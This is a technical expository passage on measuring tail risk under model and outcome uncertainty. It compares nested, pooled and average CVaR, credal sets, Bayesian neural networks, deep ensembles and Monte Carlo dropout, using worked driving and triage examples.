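Eriksson and colleagues proved that nesting two coherent risk measures gives another coherent measure. They tested nested CVaR on a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles. Each agent used an ensemble of four networks that predicted the distribution of returns. Over 20 runs, the agent that minimised nested CVaR had 341 crashes on average, with a standard error of 44. The agent that used the average CVaR had 646, and a risk-neutral agent with the same ensemble had 617. In this test, taking a tail within each model and then averaging did not reduce crashes, but taking a tail over the models as well nearly halved them. None of the ensemble agents minimised the pooled CVaR, so the experiment does not show whether pooling would have done as well as nesting.

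### Bayesian composite risk

*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ma, Chen and Xu, 2024) builds on earlier work on single decisions to bring most of these figures into one framework. The analyst chooses an inner risk measure for the outcomes under each model and an outer risk measure for the results across the posterior. Each combination gives a different objective, and several match methods that researchers had developed separately.

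| Inner measure, over trips | Outer measure, over models | Objective | Value on the two-model road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | Bayes-adaptive MDP | 2.9 |
| Mean | CVaR | CVaR over models of the mean loss | 20 |
| Mean | Maximum | Robust MDP | 20 |
| CVaR | Mean | Average CVaR | 28 |
| CVaR | CVaR | Nested CVaR | 100 |
| CVaR | Maximum | Worst-case CVaR | 100 |

If the posterior puts all its weight on one model, the outer measure has no effect and the result is that model's ordinary CVaR. The pooled CVaR is not in the table because it applies one measure to models and outcomes together. Ma and colleagues suggest using the pooled CVaR when the unknown parameter describes the context of a decision, as for the car that drives on a new road every day.

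In the framework's version for sequential decisions, the agent applies the composite measure at every step and updates its posterior between steps. One problem with nesting the measure over time is that the value can depend on the order in which rewards arrive. Ma and colleagues proved that the optimal value and policy approach those for the true model as data accumulate. The proof requires the posterior to concentrate on the true parameter, so the model family must contain the true model.

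*Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) gives a limit result for the CVaR over models of the mean loss. After N observations, this CVaR typically exceeds the true mean loss by a margin proportional to 1/√N. At κ = 0.05, the margin is about 2.06 standard deviations of the posterior on the mean loss. Suppose the crash rate on a road is the only unknown, its true value is 0.01, and the true mean loss is 1. After 1,000 trips, the standard deviation is about 0.31, so the CVaR would typically be about 1.65. After 100,000 trips, the margin would be below 0.07. The result also implies that the CVaR falls below the true mean loss in about 2 per cent of data sets.

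### A credal set with its own setting

The last row of the table needs a rule for deciding which models are plausible. Löhr and colleagues use relative likelihood, which is the probability of the data under a model divided by their probability under the best-fitting model. A model stays in the credal set if this ratio is at least α, a plausibility level between 0 and 1. A lower α admits more models. For a crash rate p and k trips without a crash, the best-fitting rate is zero and the condition is

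(1 − p)^k ≥ α, so p ≤ 1 − α^(1/k)

At α = 0.15, the largest plausible crash rate is 0.85 after one clean trip, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The earlier bound of 14 per cent after twenty clean trips comes from the same formula with α = 0.05.

For each possible decision and a fixed threshold v, their rule finds the distribution in the credal set under which the expected loss above v is highest. It then selects the decision for which this worst case is lowest:

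chosen decision = argmin over a of max over q in the set of E_q[(L_a − v)+]

Here a is a decision, L_a is its loss, and q is a distribution in the set. To find v, Löhr and colleagues try a grid of values on held-out data and keep the one that minimises the usual CVaR formula. The rule has one setting for each uncertainty, τ for the outcome tail and α for ignorance, and at the extremes it reduces to older methods:

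| Outcome-tail level τ | Plausibility level α | What the rule minimises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Expected loss under the best-fitting model |
| Below 1 | 1 | Plug-in CVaR |
| 1 | Below 1 | Worst expected loss over the credal set |
| Near 0 | Below 1 | Largest loss among outcomes the set allows |
| Any | Near 0 | Largest loss among all outcomes |

The second and third rows are the risk-averse and robust approaches described earlier.

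Image classification is harder because nobody can search through every plausible neural network. Löhr and colleagues instead measure how much training data lies near each new image. A trained network converts every image into a list of numbers, and training images with similar numbers count as evidence for their class. The size of the credal set depends on log(1/α) divided by the total evidence, so the set is wide for an image unlike anything in the training data, even if the network gives one class a high probability.

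They tested the method on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images, with blur, noise and similar corruptions at five levels of severity. They used the log-loss, which grows without limit as the probability the network assigns to the correct class approaches zero. At tail levels from 0.01 to 0.2, their method had a CVaR equal to or lower than that of three alternatives: two methods that train on the worst losses, and an ensemble-based credal set with the same decision rule. Its advantage grew with the severity of the corruption. Its mean loss was slightly higher on mildly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones. Results were similar on BloodMNIST, a collection of blood-cell images.

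A low CVaR on this test does not by itself show that a predictor is good. A predictor that gives every class the same probability is useless for diagnosis, but its log-loss is the same on every image, so it has no tail of unusually high losses. When Löhr and colleagues lowered α towards zero, their predictions approached this uniform one, and CVaR stayed low while the mean loss rose sharply. The stronger evidence for their method is that it kept both CVaR and the mean loss low under severe corruption. Its widening advantage depends on the choice of loss. With the Brier score, which cannot exceed 2, the gap did not grow in the same way.

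In a simulated triage problem, each patient is healthy or has flu or sepsis, and the system can send the patient home, treat for flu or admit to intensive care. Sending a septic patient home carries a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy one carries a loss of 8. Only about six of the 120 septic patients in the training data had an unusual presentation. Compared with the standard classifier, the credal method lowered the CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean loss from 1.63 to 1.97.

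Admitting everyone would give a CVaR of 8 and a mean cost of about 5.8. When Löhr and colleagues applied the decision rule to the standard classifier or to an ensemble's credal sets, it admitted nearly every patient and so came close to these values. The credal method did better because its sets were wide only for unusual patients. With 30 unusual septic patients in the training data, the ensemble version did slightly better than the credal method, at 6.36 against 6.49. How the set responds to missing data therefore seems to matter most when data are scarce.

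### The hazard that the data do not show

Löhr and colleagues used a driving task that separates the effect of the credal set from the effect of CVaR. A car moves on a small grid. Each step adds 1 to the loss, a crash adds 8 and ends the trip, and reaching the goal subtracts 40. The direct route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a crash probability of 0.1, so about 27 per cent of trips end in a crash. The detour takes 26 steps and is safe. The direct route has a mean loss of −20.4 and the detour always has a loss of −14, so an agent that minimises mean loss should take the direct route. CVaR at τ = 0.1 averages the loss over the worst tenth of trips, which on the direct route are all crashes, so an agent that minimises CVaR should take the detour.

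The agents planned from a fixed data set with 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell but only k observations of each hazard cell, where k ranged from 1 to 50. Löhr and colleagues drew 150 data sets for each value of k and drove each planned route 1,000 times.

- An agent that minimised the mean loss under the estimated crash rates crashed in about 27 per cent of trips, whatever the value of k.
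- An agent that minimised CVaR under the same estimates drove into the hazard while k was small and switched to the detour once it had enough observations.
- The credal agent, with α = 0.15, never crashed at any k.

The second agent failed for the same reason as the analyst with twenty clean trips. Eight observations of a hazard cell have a 43 per cent chance of including no crash. The credal agent would allow for a rate of up to 0.21 in such a cell. If all three cells on the route had that rate, about half of the trips would end in a crash.

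The result was the same on a larger map, with 8,126 free cells and a crash probability of 0.012 in each hazard cell. The plug-in CVaR agent took the shortcut up to k = 67. At k = 90 it still crossed the hazard in 73 per cent of the data sets, and it was safe only from k = 167. Rarer crashes take more data to show up in an estimate, so an agent that relies on estimates alone stays unsafe for longer. The credal agent took the detour at every k.

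Both maps put a real hazard in the cells with little data, which is the most favourable case for a credal agent. Neither map shows how much worse the agent does when it avoids an unfamiliar road that is actually safe, and the difference could be large. On the small map, the agent would need about 54 crash-free observations of each of the three cells before the worst-case probability of a crash fell below τ. Since the agent plans from a fixed data set, it would never collect them itself.

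The credal agent also needs plenty of data about the safe route. Even after 1,000 crash-free observations, each ordinary cell has a plausible crash rate of up to 0.0019, which adds up to 4.6 per cent over the detour's 25 intermediate cells. With 100 observations per cell, the total would be 38 per cent, and the detour would no longer look safe. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that the agent chooses the detour only if its cells are sampled often enough. They leave open how sensitive their image method is to the quality of the network's internal representation and whether its credal sets can have formal guarantees.

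### Choosing a figure

The choice depends partly on how many trips share the same unknown model. For a single trip, the pooled CVaR is the natural figure, because both uncertainties affect the outcome. For a fleet that makes 1,000 trips on the two-model road, randomness nearly averages out, and the average loss per trip in the worst 5 per cent of cases is about 21, close to the CVaR over models of the mean loss, which is 20. For a large fleet, the two approaches therefore give almost the same answer, as long as the analyst applies the pooled CVaR to the fleet's total loss and not to a single trip.

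Nested CVaR suits a regulator who wants the worst trips to be acceptable under nearly every plausible model. The average CVaR is most useful as a baseline for measuring the effect of epistemic uncertainty. With abundant data, the average, pooled and nested figures approach the plug-in CVaR, so the simplest calculation is good enough. A worst case over a credal set suits situations where a mistake would be catastrophic and nobody can defend a particular set of beliefs.

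Critics usually say that worst cases are too conservative, as Rigter did of robust MDPs. For this reason, *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2021) replaces the set with a posterior over models and takes the CVaR of the expected cost under that posterior, with κ controlling the degree of caution.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the criticism with a share price that rises on two of five days. A robust analyst might allow any probability of a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 and plan for 0.6 as the worst case. The observed result has a probability of about 0.35 if the true value is 0.4 but only 0.23 if it is 0.6, so they conclude that planning for 0.6 is too conservative. The example supports their point that a set discards information about which models fit better. But the likelihood of 0.6 is two thirds that of 0.4, so five days of data provide hardly any evidence against it.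 Whether the worst case is too conservative depends on how the analyst chooses the set's boundary.

A posterior avoids that boundary but depends on a prior, which, as Ma and colleagues note, may come from subjective judgement. On the two-model road, the belief held before the ten clean trips has a large effect on the figures afterwards:

| Earlier belief in the dangerous model | Pooled CVaR after ten clean trips | Nested CVaR after ten clean trips |
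|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| 0.10 | 24.9 | 40.8 |
| 0.50 | 60.3 | 100 |

Three analysts with the same data could therefore report a nested CVaR of 22, 41 or 100. Löhr and colleagues present their credal sets as an alternative that needs no prior, but choosing α also takes judgement and can affect the result just as much. If the clean trips are the only data and α is 0.15, the dangerous model leaves the set after the ninth trip, and the worst-case CVaR drops at once from 100 to 20. If α is 0.05, the same drop comes after the fifteenth trip.

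## Estimating both uncertainties with Bayesian networks, ensembles and dropout

In the two-model road example, the analyst started with two crash probabilities and a degree of belief in each model. An engineer who starts with only a log of real trips must estimate both by fitting neural networks to the log. The usual methods are Bayesian neural networks, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. None of them is new, but *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compares these three because they are still among the most common.

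In all three methods, the network outputs a distribution of losses instead of a single number, and the width of that distribution measures the aleatoric uncertainty. Each method also produces several plausible settings of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each setting is one model θ, and disagreement between the models' predictions measures the epistemic uncertainty. The methods differ mainly in how they find these settings.

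### Choosing an output for the noise

The simplest output is a mean and a variance, which together define a normal distribution. This works badly when most losses are small and a few are disastrous. The twenty trips over the pass have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 21.3. A normal distribution with those values has a CVaR of 53 at τ = 0.05 and 36 at τ = 0.25, while the trips' actual CVaRs are 100 and 28.8. Even a network that learned the mean and variance perfectly would understate the CVaR at τ = 0.05 by almost half.

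The network can also output a list of quantiles, where the 95 per cent quantile is the VaR at τ = 0.05. Training for that quantile uses a penalty of 0.95 for each minute by which a loss exceeds the prediction and 0.05 for each minute by which it falls short. The average penalty is lowest when 5 per cent of losses lie above the prediction. CVaR is roughly the average of the predicted quantiles in the tail.

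Quantiles require no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but too few of them can miss a rare loss. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its method with 50 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest at 98 per cent. If a crash has a probability of 1 per cent and causes a loss of 100, and the loss is otherwise zero, all 50 quantiles are zero, and so is the CVaR computed from them. The correct CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 20.

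A more flexible option is to give the network a random number as an extra input. Its output then varies between runs even when the weights and other inputs are fixed, and its distribution can have almost any shape.

### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training finds one setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over the weights and uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior:

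p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

To predict the loss for a new input x, it averages over that posterior:

p(L | x, data) = ∫ p(L | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ

This average is the pooled distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly for a modern network, whose posterior has many separate peaks, so engineers replace the posterior with a simpler distribution or draw samples from it.

**Variational inference** replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. Training looks for the q that minimises

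− Σ over n of E_{θ∼q}[log p(L_n | x_n, θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The sum measures how badly weights drawn from q predict the training losses L_n. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. More data adds terms to the sum but not to the divergence, so q narrows around the weights that fit the data. To make a prediction, the engineer draws perhaps 50 weight settings from q and runs the network once with each.

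Bayesian neural networks that store a mean and a standard deviation for every weight have twice as many parameters as networks that store a single value. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, add that these networks take longer to converge.

The typical failure is a q that is too narrow. One cause is the assumption that the weights are independent. If two weights have a normal posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each weight only 44 per cent of its correct standard deviation. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) measured the error from this assumption in small networks and found that it was large in shallow networks but fell rapidly with depth.

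Even in deep networks, q still usually covers only one peak of the posterior. Suppose one group of weight settings attributes the winter crashes to ice, another attributes them to speed, and both fit the data well. A q centred on the ice group leaves out an equally plausible explanation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, gives this as an explanation for why Bayesian networks have consistently done worse than ensembles in benchmarks. But the benchmarks it cites are from 2019 and 2020, before newer variational algorithms such as IVON, which *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) includes among its methods.

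**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** (HMC) draws samples from the posterior itself. It treats a weight setting as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose low points are the most probable weights. It gives the particle a random push, follows it through many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the position where it stops. If HMC runs for long enough, the accepted positions are a sample from the posterior.

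Each small step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needs a pass through all the training data. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report that a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes, and they spread the work over 512 specialised chips. They do not recommend HMC for practical use, but it is useful as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

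On standard image and text tasks, they found that HMC could predict substantially better than deep ensembles. The ensembles' predictions differed from HMC's, but less than those of standard variational inference did. HMC generalised surprisingly poorly when the test data differed systematically from the training data. This matters for estimating tail risk, because even a very good approximation to the posterior may predict badly in unfamiliar conditions.

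Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) also has limits as a reference. Separate HMC runs agreed closely on about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, a set of small images, but differed greatly on some individual weights. The posterior that HMC samples also depends on the chosen prior and network, either of which may be wrong.

**Latent inputs** let a Bayesian network represent noise with more than one peak. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use the model

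L = f(x, z; θ) + ε

Here z is a latent random input with a normal distribution, and ε is normally distributed noise. z represents whatever affects the outcome but is missing from the data, such as a slow lorry on the road. During training, the method estimates a distribution for the weights and for z on each past trip. For a new trip, it draws z from the original normal distribution, because nothing is known yet about the missing factors on that trip.

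In one test, the outcome was 10 sin x or 10 cos x with equal probability, plus noise with a variance of 1. At x = 0, the outcomes cluster around 0 and 10. A normal distribution with the correct mean and variance would make 5 the most likely outcome, although values near 5 almost never occur. Its CVaR at τ = 0.05 would be 15.5, while the true value is 11.8. With 750 training points, the latent-input network learned both peaks.

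The two sources of randomness also make the uncertainties easy to separate. Fixing θ and drawing many values of z and ε gives the outcome distribution under one model. Repeating this for many draws of θ shows how much that distribution varies between models.

The choice of approximation still affects the split between the two uncertainties. Depeweg and colleagues chose q using a divergence from a family that includes the one used in standard variational inference. Their preferred setting gave a split similar to HMC's, but the standard variational setting did not. In an earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), they wrote that the advantage of their preferred setting needed further study.

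### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a method that avoids distributions over weights altogether. Each network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimises

log σ²(x) / 2 + (L − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

This is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, apart from a constant. Predicting a small variance increases the penalty for errors, while predicting a large variance increases the logarithmic term. For a given squared error, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals that error, so the network learns the typical squared error for inputs like x.

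The engineer trains several networks this way, five by default, each with different random starting weights and a different ordering of the same data. The final prediction is the equally weighted average of their distributions. Training and prediction each require about five times as much computation as for one network, but the five can run in parallel.

Random starting weights are enough to make the networks differ because training can end at many weight settings that all fit well. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own bootstrap sample, a random sample of the data drawn with replacement, but this made performance worse. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct data points, and neural networks benefit from seeing more data.

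They also compared their method with a common shortcut, in which the networks predict only a mean and the spread of their predictions is used as the whole uncertainty. On a toy problem with 20 data points, learning the variance gave better results. This is consistent with the recipe, since networks can all predict the same mean even when the outcome is very noisy.

Ensemble disagreement only roughly approximates posterior uncertainty. A posterior weights each explanation by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand, whereas an ensemble weights it by how many of the random starting points lead to it. Five networks also cover only five points in parameter space, not the regions around them. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) describes an ensemble as a variational approximation made of such points, and combines ensembles with dropout and similar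 methods to cover the region around each one. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, trains several variational networks from different starting points for much the same reason.

The lack of an explicit prior causes a more serious problem for tail risk. Suppose five networks learn from the twenty clean trips. All five can fit the data perfectly by predicting no crash anywhere, and their agreement would then look like low epistemic uncertainty. Bootstrapping does not help, because every resample also contains only clean trips. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) describe the same failure with rewards, where an ensemble may learn to predict zero in every state if every observed reward is zero.

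Their remedy is to add a second network with fixed random weights to each member. Training adjusts only the original network, so that the sum of the two fits the data. The members then agree where there is plenty of data, but their random networks can make them disagree elsewhere. For linear models with normal noise, a version that also adds noise to the training data gives exact samples from the posterior. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, where the result depends on whether the random functions represent reasonable prior beliefs.

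The members of an ensemble can disagree in the right places but by too little. *CLEAR* (2025) discusses an earlier comparison in which the epistemic estimate had a good shape but was many times too small. It criticises ensembles for adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with equal weight, even if their scales are wrong.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was originally meant to stop a network from relying too heavily on any of its hidden units. At each training step, it sets a random selection of them to zero. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on.

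Each prediction then uses a random mask, which is a pattern of units to switch off, and so comes from a slightly different network. Running the network T times on the same input gives T predictions ŷ_t. Their average is the final prediction, and the predictive variance is

s² + (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − ((1/T) Σ ŷ_t)²

The last two terms are the variance of the T predictions, which represents epistemic uncertainty. The constant s² represents noise and is the same for every input in the original method. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) uses a later version by Kendall and Gal, in which the network also predicts a variance. The average of these predicted variances is the aleatoric part.

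Dropout is popular mainly because it needs only one network and ordinary training. Prediction takes T runs of the network instead of one, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this extra computation can still be significant.

Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout amounts to variational inference with an approximate posterior q, under which columns of the weight matrices are randomly set to zero. But the engineer usually chooses the dropout rate in advance, and that rate largely determines how wide q is.

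Suppose a network has to learn only the average delay m on a road. It has K hidden units, each of which adds w to the prediction if it is kept, and each unit is kept with probability r. Apart from a constant, the expected squared error in training is

(m − rKw)² + r(1 − r)Kw²

This is smallest at w = m/(rK + 1 − r), and the standard deviation of the predictions is then w√(r(1 − r)K). The number of trips does not appear in this formula. With K = 100, m = 10 minutes and individual delays that vary with a standard deviation of 5, the results are:

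| Number of trips | Standard error of the average delay | Dropout spread, 10% dropped | Dropout spread, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.12 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

With 10 per cent dropout, the spread happens to be about right after 200 trips. After 20 trips it is far too small, and after 20,000 it is far too large.

Osband and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the dropout rate is fixed, copying every data point leaves the trained dropout distribution unchanged, so the spread is the same whether the network saw an observation once or a thousand times. They call the example somewhat contrived. They also mention a variant that learns the dropout rate from the data, but say it has no guarantee on how quickly or closely it approaches the true posterior.

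In the small example, the spread is also proportional to the predicted delay. This may help explain why dropout sometimes seems to detect unfamiliar inputs. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extrapolated from them. The estimated uncertainty increased far from the data for a network with ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit. They had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty easy to see for a network with tanh units, whose output is bounded.

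Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested dropout on data with a gap. They fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 points, with none in the middle of the range. Uncertainty rose in the gap for both a Bayesian network fitted by a form of HMC and a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that defines a distribution over curves directly. The dropout network's uncertainty stayed nearly constant across the range. Combining dropout networks trained from different starting points made the uncertainty rise in the gap, but this gives up the advantage of training only one network.

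These were small problems, and the dropout network used ReLU units while the Bayesian one used tanh, so the method was not the only difference. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting dropout entirely would take further experiments. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) is more favourable to dropout. It compares dropout to training on different samples of the data, and argues that this similarity explains why dropout uncertainty is often well calibrated and useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. But it acknowledges that dropping units at prediction time is not the same as retraining on different data. Anyone who wants to use dropout for tail risk should at least check that the spread of its predictions grows when they remove part of the training data.

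### Splitting the variance and the entropy

With any of the three methods, the engineer ends up with several models that each predict a distribution. Suppose an ensemble of five networks predicts the following delays for a trip, each as a normal distribution:

| Member | Mean | Variance | CVaR at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 12.2 |
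| 5 | 10 | 12 | 17.1 |

Let m_θ and s²_θ be the mean and variance under model θ. The average of L² under that model is s²_θ + m²_θ, so under the pooled distribution it is the average of s²_θ + m²_θ over the models. Subtracting the square of the pooled mean gives the pooled variance:

Var(L) = average of s²_θ + (average of m²_θ − (average of m_θ)²)

The bracket is the variance of the models' means, so this can be written as

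Var(L) = average of the variances + variance of the means

By the law of total variance, the pooled variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Depeweg and colleagues treat the first term as aleatoric, because it is the noise that remains once the model is known, and the second as epistemic. For the five members, the average variance is 10. Their means average 6 and have a variance of 4.4, so the pooled variance is 14.4, and just under a third of it is epistemic.

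The 4.4 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by five, which treats the five networks as the whole posterior. If they are instead a random sample from a larger posterior, dividing by four gives an unbiased estimate of the variance, 5.5. The difference is noticeable because the ensemble is so small.

The entropy split mentioned earlier has a similar derivation. For a set of possible outcomes y, the pooled probability p(y) is the average of p(y | θ), so the pooled entropy is

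H(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) = −average over θ of Σ p(y | θ) log p(y)

The entropy under a single model is −Σ p(y | θ) log p(y | θ). Subtracting its average from the pooled entropy leaves

I(y; θ) = average over θ of Σ p(y | θ) log [p(y | θ) / p(y)]

This remainder is the mutual information between the outcome and the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the models make the same prediction. In the two-model road example, the pooled entropy is 0.131 (using natural logarithms) and the average entropy is 0.100. The mutual information is therefore 0.031, or 23 per cent of the pooled entropy, which is the epistemic share given earlier.

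Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much seeing the outcome is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model. This makes it useful for deciding where to collect data. Depeweg and colleagues used it to choose new training points in three toy problems. In two of them, the resulting model predicted test data better than a model whose points were chosen by total entropy. In the third, which had two-peaked noise, the two models performed about the same.

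### From variance and entropy to the tail

Neither split describes the tail. Variance counts an unusually short trip the same as an unusually long one. The entropy of a crash forecast depends only on the probability of a crash. If each crash were ten times worse, both parts of the entropy would stay the same, but every CVaR would rise tenfold.

The epistemic part of the variance also does not capture some disagreement about risk. If all five members predicted a mean of 6 and kept their different variances, the variance of the means would be zero, but their CVaRs at τ = 0.05 would still range from 10.1 to 14.3.

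The more direct approach is to compute CVaR separately for each member and look at the spread. For a normal distribution at τ = 0.05, CVaR is the mean plus 2.063 standard deviations, which gives the values in the table's last column. They range from 9.1 to 17.1, with an average of 12.4 and a standard deviation of 2.8. An operator with a CVaR limit of 15 would see that four of the five models meet it.

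The pooled CVaR is 14.7, of which 2.3 comes from uncertainty about the model. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest replacing the pooled distribution with a normal distribution to make quantiles easier to compute. A normal with the same mean and variance has a CVaR of only 13.8, because it lacks the long upper tail created by the fifth member.

Five ensemble members are too few to estimate a model tail smaller than 20 per cent. Each has a weight of 0.2, so the nested CVaR is 17.1 for any model-tail level κ up to 0.2. An engineer who sets κ to 0.05 gets the worst of the five networks, which may be quite different from the worst 5 per cent of the posterior.

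Simulation error can also look like disagreement between ensemble members. If the engineer estimates each CVaR from 100 simulated trips, the estimate for a member with a standard deviation of 3 minutes has a sampling error of roughly 0.7 minutes, so even five identical models would give different CVaR estimates. With 1,000 trips per member, the error falls to about 0.2 minutes.

### Ensembles that predict return distributions

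Networks in distributional reinforcement learning predict the distribution of the total return directly, without simulating each trip. As Osband and colleagues point out, this distribution is not a belief about the average return, so on its own it cannot separate the two uncertainties. It is most misleading where data are scarce, because epistemic uncertainty can also change the distribution's width.

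Clements and colleagues used several networks, each of which predicts a list of quantiles. If y_i(θ) is quantile i according to network θ, their two measures are:

- Epistemic: the variance of y_i(θ) across networks, averaged over the quantiles.
- Aleatoric: the average of y_i(θ) across networks for each quantile, followed by the variance of those averages.

These add up to the total variance, as in the split used by Depeweg and colleagues, but the shares can differ. For the five members above, with many quantiles each, averaging the quantiles gives a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the average of the members' standard deviations, 3.09. The aleatoric part is then 9.6 instead of 10, and the epistemic part is 4.8 instead of 4.4.

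The difference arises because the networks predict different noise levels for the road. Clements and colleagues count this variation as epistemic, while the ordinary variance split leaves it in the aleatoric part. Their version seems better suited to tail risk because it detects differences in the predicted spread of losses even when the predicted means are all the same.

It also explains their claim that the variance of a single network's quantiles is a biased estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. That variance averages 10 across the five members, which is too high under their definition but exactly right under the definition of Depeweg and colleagues. The claim matters more in practice far from the data, where one network's quantiles may be widely spread only because of a lack of training.

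Running many networks is expensive, so Clements and colleagues estimate both parts from two networks, A and B. The epistemic estimate is half the average squared difference between matching quantiles, and the aleatoric estimate is the covariance of the two lists. Suppose the networks predict these quantiles of the loss:

| | Lowest | | Middle | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
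| Network B | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 28 |

The epistemic estimate is 20.8 and the aleatoric estimate is 41.2. Network A alone would give a variance of 20, and network B alone would give 88. Almost all the disagreement comes from the highest quantile, but averaging over all five quantiles hides this. The estimates are unbiased if A and B are independent draws from the posterior, but two draws can easily be unrepresentative. Clements and colleagues prove that the resulting error disappears as the number of quantiles grows, provided that the network's outputs are uncorrelated. This lack of correlation is unlikely when the outputs all come from the same hidden layers.

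They tested the estimates on a small grid with a cliff. The route along the edge had the better average result, but wind could blow the agent off. Agents that penalised aleatoric uncertainty learned to take the safe route. The agent that used the covariance fell less often during training than the one that used the variance of a single network's quantiles. That variance overestimated the noise, and the agent using it took longer to find the safe route.

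All these measures rely on disagreement, so they fail when the networks share an error. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by measuring the average squared distance from the predictions to the training target instead of to their own mean. This adds the squared difference between the average prediction and the target to the epistemic part. If every network predicts 5 and the target is 15, this measure is large, while ordinary disagreement is zero. The extra term needs a target, so it can be computed for past data but not for a new trip.

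CVaR is an average of the worst quantiles, so averaging the five members' quantiles and then computing CVaR gives the average of their CVaRs, 12.4, rather than the pooled CVaR of 14.7. An agent that averages its networks' quantiles before taking the tail therefore leaves out the 2.3 that comes from uncertainty about the model.

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car to cross intersections that have no traffic lights. The car asks a rule-based expert for help when it is uncertain. Several output heads share one network, and each predicts a return distribution. The car chooses actions by the average of the heads' CVaRs and separately uses the variance of those CVaRs to measure epistemic uncertainty. As an alternative measure, Abouelazm and colleagues tried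 the average distance between the heads' whole distributions.

They report that the CVaR version consistently did better, with a success rate of 61 per cent against 58 in the densest traffic, for example. In their detailed results, however, the alternative was slightly ahead in the densest traffic when the periods of advice were longer, at 60.6 against 59.3 per cent. Most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and each setting had only three training seeds. The experiment shows that the spread of CVaR is practical to compute during training, but does not show that this spread is a better signal than general disagreement.

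Their aleatoric measure follows Clements and colleagues but uses only the quantiles in the worst part of the distribution. The variance within the tail can be misleading. If one trip in ten on a road ends in the same kind of crash, every outcome in the worst 5 per cent is equally bad, so the tail variance is zero even though the CVaR is 100.

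## Carrying both uncertainties through learned dynamics

Each of the five networks in the last section's example predicted the delay for a whole trip at once, whereas a rollout chains many one-step predictions. A split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be correct at every step and still be badly wrong for the trip, because noise differs from step to step and partly cancels, while a model error can recur at every step and add up.

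### Twenty stretches of road

Suppose a road has 20 stretches, and x(t) is the car's delay in minutes after t of them. The car starts on time, and its delay changes according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + θ + noise

The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 and is independent across stretches. The drift θ is the average delay a stretch adds, and it is the same for all 20 stretches. The engineer doesn't know its value and has a normal posterior for it, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The loss is the final delay, x(20).

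On a single stretch, θ contributes a variance of 0.01 and the noise contributes 0.09, so 10 per cent of the variance is epistemic. Over 20 stretches, the noise variances add up to 20 × 0.09 = 1.8. The drift adds 20θ to the final delay, and the variance of 20θ is 20² × 0.01 = 4, so the epistemic share rises to 69 per cent. In general, the share after T stretches is T/(T + 9), which reaches half after nine stretches.

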